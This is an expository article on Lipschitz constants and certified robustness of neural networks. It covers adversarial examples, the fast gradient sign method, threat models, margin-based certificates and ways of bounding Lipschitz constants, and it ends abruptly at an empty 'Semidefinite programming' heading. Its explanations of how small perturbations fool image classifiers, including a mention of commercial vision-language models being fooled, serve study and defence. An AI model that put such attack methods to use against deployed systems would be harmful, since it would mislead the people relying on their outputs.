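# Lipschitz continuity and the stability of neural networks as a basis for adversarial robustness

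## Adversarial examples and the idea of a stable network

A neural network is stable if a small change to its input can change its output only a little. Interest in this property grew after 2013, when researchers found that networks that classify photographs accurately will misclassify the same photographs after changes too slight for a person to notice. The usual measure of stability is the Lipschitz constant, roughly the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. If the constant is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much, so the constant is an obvious candidate for measuring, and perhaps guaranteeing, resistance to attack. Stability here refers to the output of a trained network, not to whether its training ran smoothly.

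### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image or three for each pixel of a colour image. It outputs a score called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin at an input is the highest logit minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two logits tie, so the margin there is zero.

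Take a toy grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white: (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9). Suppose that a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and that its cat logit exceeds its dog logit by

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + 0.6.$$

The gap for this image is 0.1, so the prediction is cat, with a margin of 0.1. Suppose a perturbation, meaning a change added to the image, lowers the first and third pixels by 0.03 and raises the second and fourth by 0.03. Each of the four changes reduces the gap by 0.03, so the gap falls to −0.02 and the prediction becomes dog, although no pixel changes by more than 3% of the full range.

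The size of that perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, here 0.03. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the four squared changes, here 0.06. A perturbation that lowers the first pixel by 0.06 and leaves the rest alone has the same $\ell_2$ norm but twice the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It doesn't change the prediction, because it reduces the gap of 0.1 by only 0.06.

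The same arithmetic applies to real pictures. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 118 defended CIFAR-10 models under the two customary limits on the attacker, which are 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ limit lets an attacker shift every number by 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Shifting every number by that much gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. The $\ell_2$ limit allows a shift of about 2.3 steps in every number, or of half the full range in a single number. Each limit allows perturbations that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without the norm and limit used to measure it.

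### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and changed each input value by 0.007, after which the network labelled it a gibbon. This change corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

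Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is the one that turned the toy cat into a dog. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each number increases the error. The attacker then changes every number by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up. For a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a change of $\varepsilon$ per input can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This was 0.12 for the four-pixel image, and it would be about 92 for 3,072 inputs with weights of the same size, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation stayed at 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that roughly linear behavior in a high-dimensional space is enough to make a network vulnerable, even without unusual irregularities.

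Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel out. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested both kinds of distortion on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. When random noise made the digits barely readable, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial distortions about one sixteenth as large fooled their target network every time. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain the difference geometrically in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. In a space of many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that does the damage.

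This is why ordinary testing is a poor measure of how well a system resists attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Larger and newer models still have this problem. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

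### Threat models, attacks and proofs

Any model will fail if the attacker may do anything, such as replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

Some attackers accept any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. Bastounis and colleagues made a network label one photograph of a peacock as a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster, using a different invisible perturbation each time. A malware author cares about only one kind of error, where a malicious program is classified as harmless.

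A white-box attacker knows the network's full parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries or train a substitute. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the white-box case, just as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the cipher and lacks only the key. Keeping the parameters secret offers only limited protection, because adversarial examples built against one network often fool another. When Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial images of digits against one network, a second network misclassified 40.9% of them.

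The attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest input change allowed in a stated norm. If a defence is claimed to be robust to perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm up to 1.5, an adversarial example whose perturbation has norm 3 does not refute the claim. Such an example may still be worrying in practice, because real attackers need not stay within the budget.

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version in which half of the training objective came from clean digits and half from attacked ones, which they kept regenerating against the current network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect (error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%), so the benefit came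 from the worst-case direction of the changes, not from variety in the training data.

The 17.9% error rate covers only the attack that supplied the training examples, a limitation that applies to adversarial training generally. Ideally, training would minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget, but no one can find that perturbation reliably, so training uses the worst one that some attack finds. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that this procedure minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and that the resulting models often resist the attack they were trained on but fail against new ones.

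The same gap affects measurement. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attacks that were tried. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, under the 8/255 limit, compared with 93.6% on unaltered images. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but untried attacks might succeed where these failed. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, and it depends on when the test was run. Sometimes the bound is badly misleading. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that merely garble the gradients that attacks follow, so the standard attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist and other methods can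 find them.

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction at a given input, whatever method the attacker uses. For the toy classifier, the proof is that if every pixel changes by less than 0.025, the gap changes by less than 0.1, so the prediction must stay cat. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. It is a lower bound on true robustness, because a method of proof may fail on an input that is safe.

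Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks within the budget defeat 300 of these, and a certifier proves 400 of the other 600 safe at the same radius and in the same norm. Empirical robust accuracy is then 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. True robust accuracy lies between the two, because the attacks failed on the remaining 200 images but the certifier could not prove them safe.

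Being robust and being provably robust are therefore different properties, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) stresses. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are tiny, so are its certified radii. The paper also warns that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog may have a large certified radius for that prediction. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions for this reason, so it can be measured on labelled test images but not on inputs in actual use, which come without known labels.

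### Where the idea of stability came from

Work on evading classifiers began in security research. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers, including some neural networks, by solving for a suitable change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks and proposed a way to think about its cause. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) credits the paper by Szegedy and colleagues with the idea that a network's Lipschitz constant is related to its resistance to attack.

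A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If one layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 3, and the next by a factor of at most 2, then the two together can stretch it by a factor of at most 6. Multiplying the bounds for each layer therefore gives a bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds, in the $\ell_2$ norm, for AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition competition in 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers.

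| Layer | Upper bound on the stretch |
|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

All eight figures are above 1, so every layer, including the first, may enlarge a perturbation. Ignoring the normalization layers in between, the figures multiply to about 793,000, so a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.001 might move the logits by as much as 793.

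The product of the layer bounds is only an upper bound on how much the network can stretch a change to its input. It assumes that the change one layer stretches most is also the change the next layer stretches most, through every layer, which need not be true. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small enough bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds do not show that they do. They had found their adversarial examples by searching for them, and the layer bounds were only consistent with the results. They also suggested penalising large layer bounds during training, an idea that later work developed much further.

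It is unclear whether the sensitivity of a network's output shows how secure the network is. The answer depends on which of three claims the Lipschitz constant is used to support, and each needs different evidence. The first is a guarantee for individual predictions. A small constant together with a decent margin proves that no perturbation within some radius can change the prediction, though the radius may be too small to be useful. The second claim is that attacks succeed more often against networks with larger constants. This has to be tested by experiment, and the AlexNet figures give no assurance that it is true. The third and boldest claim is that a working system is secure, which depends both on the proof and on whether attackers will confine themselves to the changes it covers.

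## The Lipschitz constant and the guarantee it gives

A guarantee for a single prediction depends on the network's Lipschitz constant and on the margin at that input.

### Definition

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, define the constant for functions between any two metric spaces. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its members, such as the set of all images of a given size with the $\ell_2$ norm of their difference. A function $f$ from a space $X$ to a space $Y$ is Lipschitz continuous if some number $K$ satisfies

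$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le K \, d_X(x, x')$$

for every pair of points $x$ and $x'$ in $X$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest such $K$. Put another way, it is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance, or the limit that the ratios approach if no pair attains it.

Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. The function $x^2$ gets steeper without limit as $x$ grows, so no $K$ works for all pairs of inputs. The predicted class has no finite constant either, because it jumps from cat to dog between inputs arbitrarily close together on either side of the decision boundary. Researchers therefore measure the constant of the logits, which change continuously.

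The global constant covers every pair of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs inside some region, usually a ball around one input. For example, $x^2$ has a local constant of 2 between −1 and 1. A local constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) points out that the global constant has to hold even for very distant pairs, so it can poorly describe how a network behaves near a given image.

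For a network, both distances are measured with norms, and the input and output norms may differ. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write $K_{p \to q}$ for a constant that compares an $\ell_p$ distance between inputs with an $\ell_q$ distance between outputs. The constant's value depends on the norms chosen. In the toy classifier for four-pixel images, the perturbation that turned cat into dog changed the gap between the two logits by 0.12, which is twice the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm of 0.06 and four times its $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03. No perturbation changes the gap by a larger multiple of either norm, so the gap has a Lipschitz constant of 2 for $\ell_2$ changes and 4 for $\ell_\infty$ changes.

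### The constant as the steepest slope

Nobody can check every pair of inputs, but for a differentiable network it is enough to know the slope at every point. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of slopes at $x$, with one row for each logit and one column for each input number. A very small perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by approximately $J(x)\delta$. The norm of the Jacobian, $\|J(x)\|$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any $\delta$, given the chosen input and output norms. The Lipschitz constant over a region is the largest value of this norm:

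$$L = \sup_{x} \|J(x)\|.$$

To see why, suppose the straight line from $x$ to $x'$ is divided into tiny steps. Each step moves the logits by at most $L$ times its length, so together the steps move them by at most $L$ times the distance from $x$ to $x'$. No smaller constant would work, because at a point where the Jacobian's norm is close to its largest value, a tiny step in the most stretched direction moves the logits by nearly $L$ times its length. The argument requires the line to stay inside the region, which is why Luo and colleagues state the result for convex regions. Balls and the whole input space are both convex.

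If the output is a single number, the Jacobian is the gradient. The gradient's size is its $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ perturbations and its $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The toy gap, $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + 0.6$, has gradient $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, so its $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms are again 2 and 4.

Most image networks are not differentiable everywhere, because they use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU's graph has a corner at zero, so the graph of a network built from it consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the slope is undefined. ReLU still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it never increases the distance between two points, and Szegedy and colleagues relied on this fact.

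*LipBaB* (2021) concludes that a calculation of the Lipschitz constant can ignore the creases. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a slope almost everywhere. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) use this theorem to estimate constants in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*. On a crease, mathematicians replace the Jacobian with Clarke's generalized Jacobian, the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. A theorem in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) relates the constant to the largest norm in these sets. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them, so a crease can't be steeper than the pieces around it.

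A network with one input $x$ and two ReLUs shows all this at once. Let its cat logit minus its dog logit be

$$g(x) = \max(0, 100x - 50) - \max(0, 100x - 51) - 0.5.$$

This gap is −0.5 for every $x$ below 0.5, rises with slope 100 between 0.5 and 0.51, and stays at 0.5 from there on. The network therefore predicts dog below 0.505 and cat above it. At $x = 0.5$, where the slope changes from 0 to 100, the generalized Jacobian contains every slope from 0 to 100. The gap's global Lipschitz constant is 100, but its local constant is 0 over any interval where the gap is flat.

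### The margin guarantee

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a simpler version that uses the constant of the whole logit vector. Suppose this constant is $L$, with both input and output distances in the $\ell_2$ norm, and suppose the margin at some input is $m$. Then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

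$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the prediction.

For the proof, it is enough to compare the logit of the predicted class with that of any one other class. Let a perturbation $\delta$ change the first logit by $a$ and the second by $b$.

1. By the definition of $L$, the whole logit vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Two of its entries can't move further than the whole, so $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le L\|\delta\|_2$.

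2. The gap between the two logits changes by $a - b$. The worst case for the prediction is that the top logit falls while the rival rises, which shrinks the gap by $|a| + |b|$.

3. For a fixed value of $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, the sum $|a| + |b|$ is largest when the two changes are equal in size, and it is then $\sqrt{2}$ times that value. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$.

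4. The gap was at least $m$ to begin with. If $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $m$, the gap is still positive and the rival has not caught up. The same argument applies to every other rival, so the prediction stands.

With a margin of $m = 1.2$ and a Lipschitz constant of $L = 3$, the certified radius is $1.2/(1.414 \times 3) = 0.283$. At that distance, the logit vector can move by at most $3 \times 0.283 = 0.85$. If the top logit falls by 0.6 and the second rises by 0.6, they use all of this movement and reduce the margin to zero. For a given $m$ and $L$, the radius doesn't depend on the number of classes.

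Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) rearrange the formula in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* to give the margin $m$ required for a given budget $\varepsilon$, which is $m > \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. For a network with a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 1 and a budget of 36/255 (about 0.141), the margin must exceed about 0.2.

### Why some papers divide by 2L

Finlay and colleagues give the radius as $m/(2L)$, and a reader who moves between papers will meet both forms. The difference lies in what $L$ measures. If $L$ is a bound for each logit separately, nothing prevents the top logit from falling by $L\|\delta\|$ while the rival rises by the full $L\|\delta\|$ as well, so the gap can shrink by $2L\|\delta\|$. The same holds if the constant measures the output in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which records only the largest change to any logit. Luo and colleagues cover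 all these cases with one formula. If both input and output distances are in the $\ell_p$ norm, the radius is

$$\frac{m}{2^{1 - 1/p}\,L},$$

where the factor in front of $L$ is $\sqrt{2}$ for $p = 2$ and 2 for $p = \infty$.

Dividing the margin by $2L$ when $L$ is the $\ell_2$ constant of the whole vector gives a valid but needlessly small radius, 0.2 in the example instead of 0.283. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ when $L$ is a bound for each logit can give a false certificate. For example, if a network has one input $x$ and the two logits $1.2 - 3x$ and $3x$, each logit has a constant of 3, and the margin at $x = 0$ is 1.2. The logits tie at $x = 0.2$, inside the supposedly safe radius of 0.283. The original papers also contain errors of this kind. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, Anil and colleagues give the safety condition as a margin above $L\varepsilon/2$, but it should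 be a margin above $2L\varepsilon$.

The margin and the constant must also apply to the same outputs. Many networks end with softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, but Tsuzuku and colleagues leave it out when they compute the guarantee. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has an $\ell_2$ constant of 1/2, correcting earlier papers that put it at 1. A constant for the probabilities is therefore at most half the constant for the logits, and combining it with a margin in logits would make the radius too large.

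### A sharper guarantee from local slopes

The Lipschitz constant of the logit vector depends partly on changes in the logits that don't affect the prediction. Suppose we add $100x_1$ to every logit of the network with $m = 1.2$ and $L = 3$. The gaps between logits stay the same, so the network makes the same predictions and is just as hard to attack. But its constant is now at least 138, and the certified radius drops from 0.283 to less than 0.007.

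Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this by bounding the gaps directly. Write $z_c$ for the logit of the predicted class and $z_j$ for that of a rival. As the input moves from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the gap $z_c - z_j$ shrinks by at most the length of the journey times the steepest slope of the gap along the way. The steepest slope in a ball around $x$ is what they call the local cross-Lipschitz constant. Their guarantee for $\ell_p$ perturbations is the radius

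$$\max_{R > 0} \; \min\left\{ R, \; \min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{y \in B_p(x,R)} \|\nabla z_c(y) - \nabla z_j(y)\|_q} \right\},$$

where $B_p(x,R)$ is the ball of radius $R$ around $x$ and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The fraction is a gap divided by a slope, as before. The cap at $R$ is there because nothing outside the ball has entered the calculation. A larger ball raises the cap but may take in steeper ground, so the formula picks the best compromise.

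At $x = 0.9$, the one-input network predicts cat with a gap of 0.5. The global constant of 100 certifies a radius of only 0.005. The gap is constant on any ball around $x$ that doesn't reach the climb, so the local argument certifies every radius up to 0.39. The decision boundary is 0.395 away. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a local theorem of this kind and handles the flat case in the same way, since a function that is constant on a ball has no adversarial examples there.

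A certificate needs an upper bound on the slope at every point the attacker can reach, not just the slope at the input. At $x = 0.9$ the slope is zero, which would suggest that no perturbation could matter. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that gradient size at a point gives a false sense of security for this reason.

A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so Hein and Andriushchenko's radius is exact. For the toy classifier it is 0.1/4 = 0.025, as before, and a perturbation of exactly that size produces a tie. For neural networks, they derived the bound only for a single hidden layer, because the calculation grows quickly with depth. Their local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

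Tsuzuku and colleagues give an intermediate version that suits deeper networks. The last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the same outputs, using the difference between the logits' weights. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, and $w_c$ and $w_j$ are the weights for the two logits, the gap has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_c - w_j\|_2$. This bound is still global, but it excludes changes that the last layer adds equally to both logits.

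### Why the constant means nothing without the margin

Dividing all the logits of a network by 10 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 10. The order of the logits at every input stays the same, so the predictions and adversarial examples do not change. In the running example, $L$ falls from 3 to 0.3 and $m$ from 1.2 to 0.12, so the radius is still $0.12/(1.414 \times 0.3) = 0.283$.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that any ordinary network has some constant $L$, and that dividing its logits by $L$ gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness to attack. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of margin to constant, so a low constant does not by itself make a network robust, and ranking two networks by their constants is meaningless unless their logits are on the same scale.

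The bound of about 793,000 for AlexNet cannot be judged without knowing the network's margins. It would certify an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 at any input with a margin above roughly 112,000, but a radius of only about 0.000009 at an input with a margin of 10.

Rescaling the logits changes the probabilities that softmax computes from them. With two classes, a margin of 1.2 gives the predicted class a probability of 77%, and a margin of 0.12 gives it 53%. The usual loss function rewards high probabilities for the correct class, so once a network classifies its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further just by enlarging all the logits. This raises the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. Béthune and colleagues show that scaling the logits is interchangeable with changing the loss's temperature, a number that multiplies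 the logits before the loss is computed. Methods that train for large certified radii therefore have to control the margin and the constant together.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but often a very weak one. For an image with $n$ numbers, every perturbation satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

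A perturbation reaches the right-hand side when it changes every number by the same amount, as the fast gradient sign method does. For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.4.

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is certain to stay within an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 only if its size is at most that radius divided by 55.4, or about 0.65/255. This is less than one step of an 8-bit image file, so an attacker limited to such files cannot make a change that small. The original $\ell_2$ certificate still covers a change of 36 steps to a single number, or a change of one step to any 1,296 of the 3,072 numbers.

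In the other direction, the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 36/255. For the $\ell_2$ guarantee to cover this budget, a network with a constant of 3 would need a margin of about 7.4. It is usually better to derive a new guarantee from a constant for $\ell_\infty$ changes than to convert the $\ell_2$ guarantee.

The choice of norm can change which method gives the stronger guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network on 28-by-28 images to have large certified radii, and the median radius was 1.02 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.036. Using the same network design, Kolter and Wong had certified an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images, but this guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.1. Which guarantee is more useful depends on the threat model. For example,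 if an attacker may change one grey pixel as much as the range from 0 to 1 allows, an $\ell_2$ radius above 1 rules out success, but an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 does not.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A constant that is small relative to the margin at an input guarantees robustness there, within the certified radius. The one-input network shows that a small constant is not necessary. The network's gap has a global constant of 100, but it is steep only between 0.5 and 0.51, far from an input at 0.9. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would look much like this, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes. Its global constant would reflect only the transitions.

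For a network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, while DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, needed a median of 0.97. The certified radius was thus little more than 1% of the distance at which the attack succeeded. A stronger attack might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation, so the true gap may be smaller. Most of the gap came from the method of computing $L$, which gave a value about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Even with their estimates of the local constants, a factor of 1.8 remained between the radius and the attack.

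A large local constant does not always mean vulnerability either. Suppose the gap between two logits is $1 + 0.1\sin(1000x)$. Its slope reaches 100 within a tiny distance of every input, so the formula never certifies a radius much above 0.01. But the gap always stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so no perturbation can change the prediction.

If an attack succeeds at an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ from an input with margin $m$, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least $m/(\sqrt{2}\,r)$, since a smaller constant would have ruled the attack out. For example, if an input has a margin of 1.2 and there is an adversarial example at distance 0.1 from it, the constant is at least about 8.5.

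## Computing the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

Tsuzuku and colleagues found a gap between certified radii and the size of successful attacks, and most of it came from overestimating $L$. Computing $L$ more accurately can therefore enlarge the certified radii without changing the network.

### Why the exact constant is hard to find

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, the network is linear, and its Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of the off neurons set to zero. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this Jacobian over all the patterns that some input produces. A network with $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point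 out that this usually makes an exhaustive search impossible.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights, so no algorithm is fast on every such network unless P = NP. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each active neuron adds a fixed vector to the gradient, so finding the steepest slope means finding the set of vectors with the longest sum. A vector may lengthen the sum in one set and shorten it in another, so each neuron can't be considered separately. Scaman and Virmaux chose weights for which every combination of active neurons occurs for some input, and showed that a fast method for computing the constant would also give a fast method for maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to be NP-hard.

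*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves that, for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, the constant is hard to approximate even to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs. It also gives an exact algorithm for these norms, but no exact algorithm can be fast on every network. These hardness results concern the worst case, so good bounds may still exist for a particular network. A simple grid search over the input space works well for networks with five inputs or fewer.

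Practical methods for larger networks give either an upper bound on $L$ or an estimate that may be too low. Only an upper bound can support a certificate, because a value below $L$ may make the certified radius too large.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The quickest upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' separate bounds, which Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet. In the $\ell_2$ norm, a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of $W$. The power method computes this number by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $W^\top W$ and rescaling it, until the vector points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. The full matrix of a convolutional layer may be too large to write down, so Scaman and Virmaux perform the same multiplications using automatic differentiation, the technique that computes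 gradients during training.

The product must also include a constant for each activation function. For ReLU and tanh it is 1. Luo and colleagues corrected the constant for softmax to 1/2 and the constant for sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, from 1 to 1/4. Overestimating a constant keeps the bound valid but loosens it. For example, counting four sigmoid layers at 1 each makes the product 256 times larger than necessary. Underestimating is more dangerous because the product may no longer be an upper bound. GELU has a constant of about 1.13, so counting 12 GELU layers at 1 each makes the product too small by a factor of about 4.3.

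Even with the right constants, the product can be far too large. Consider a network with two inputs and the weight matrices

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

with ReLU between them. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the second layer shrinks the number that the first layer enlarged, and enlarges the one that it shrank. Each input comes out either unchanged or as zero, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of $10^{20}$ and a true constant of 1. At a margin of 1, the true constant certifies an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.71, while the product bound certifies $7 \times 10^{-21}$.

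The same effect also occurs in trained networks, but it is weaker. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a grid search to closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Steepest slope found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
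| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about five times the grid-search value for four layers and more than 1,100 times for ten. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refinement of this bound, takes neighbouring layers in pairs and finds the on/off pattern of the ReLUs between them that best aligns the directions they stretch most. In an idealised network where each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other, each ReLU layer lowers the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. Five linear layers have four ReLU layers between them, so the bound falls by a factor of about 97.

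SeqLip searches all the patterns of a layer, so for large layers Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search instead. For one set of AlexNet weights, this gave an estimate of about 5.5 million, compared with the product bound of 36.2 million. But a greedy search can miss the worst pattern. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) warn that the result may then be below the true constant, in which case it would no longer support a certificate.

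For the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, Pintore and Després replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and take the norm of the product. They proved that this gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of the separate norms. For the diagonal example, the bound is exactly 1, however many pairs there are. The method does not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights, so it helps less when cancellation keeps the true constant small.

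### Networks with random weights

Theory can show how the true constant grows with depth if the weights are random, as they are before training starts. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied networks with $d$ inputs, $H$ hidden layers and one output. They drew the weights from normal distributions scaled so that a hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, which are constants added before each activation, they proved that with high probability the Lipschitz constant is within a fixed factor of

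$$\sqrt{d \ln(eH)} \ \text{ for } \ell_2 \text{ changes}, \qquad d\sqrt{\ln(eH)} \ \text{ for } \ell_\infty \text{ changes}.$$

Depth therefore matters very little. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ from 1 to about 1.8, whereas the product bound grows by a factor of about 11,600, because each of the nine added weight matrices has a spectral norm of about 2.8. Input dimension matters much more, especially for $\ell_\infty$ changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ in the $\ell_2$ formula is about 55, while the factor $d$ in the $\ell_\infty$ formula is 3,072.

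With biases, the proved upper bound also grows with the square root of the depth, and it no longer quite matches the lower bound. These results may not hold for trained networks, because training changes the weights. But they show that a product bound's rapid growth with depth is not evidence that the true constant grows the same way.

### Semidefinite programming

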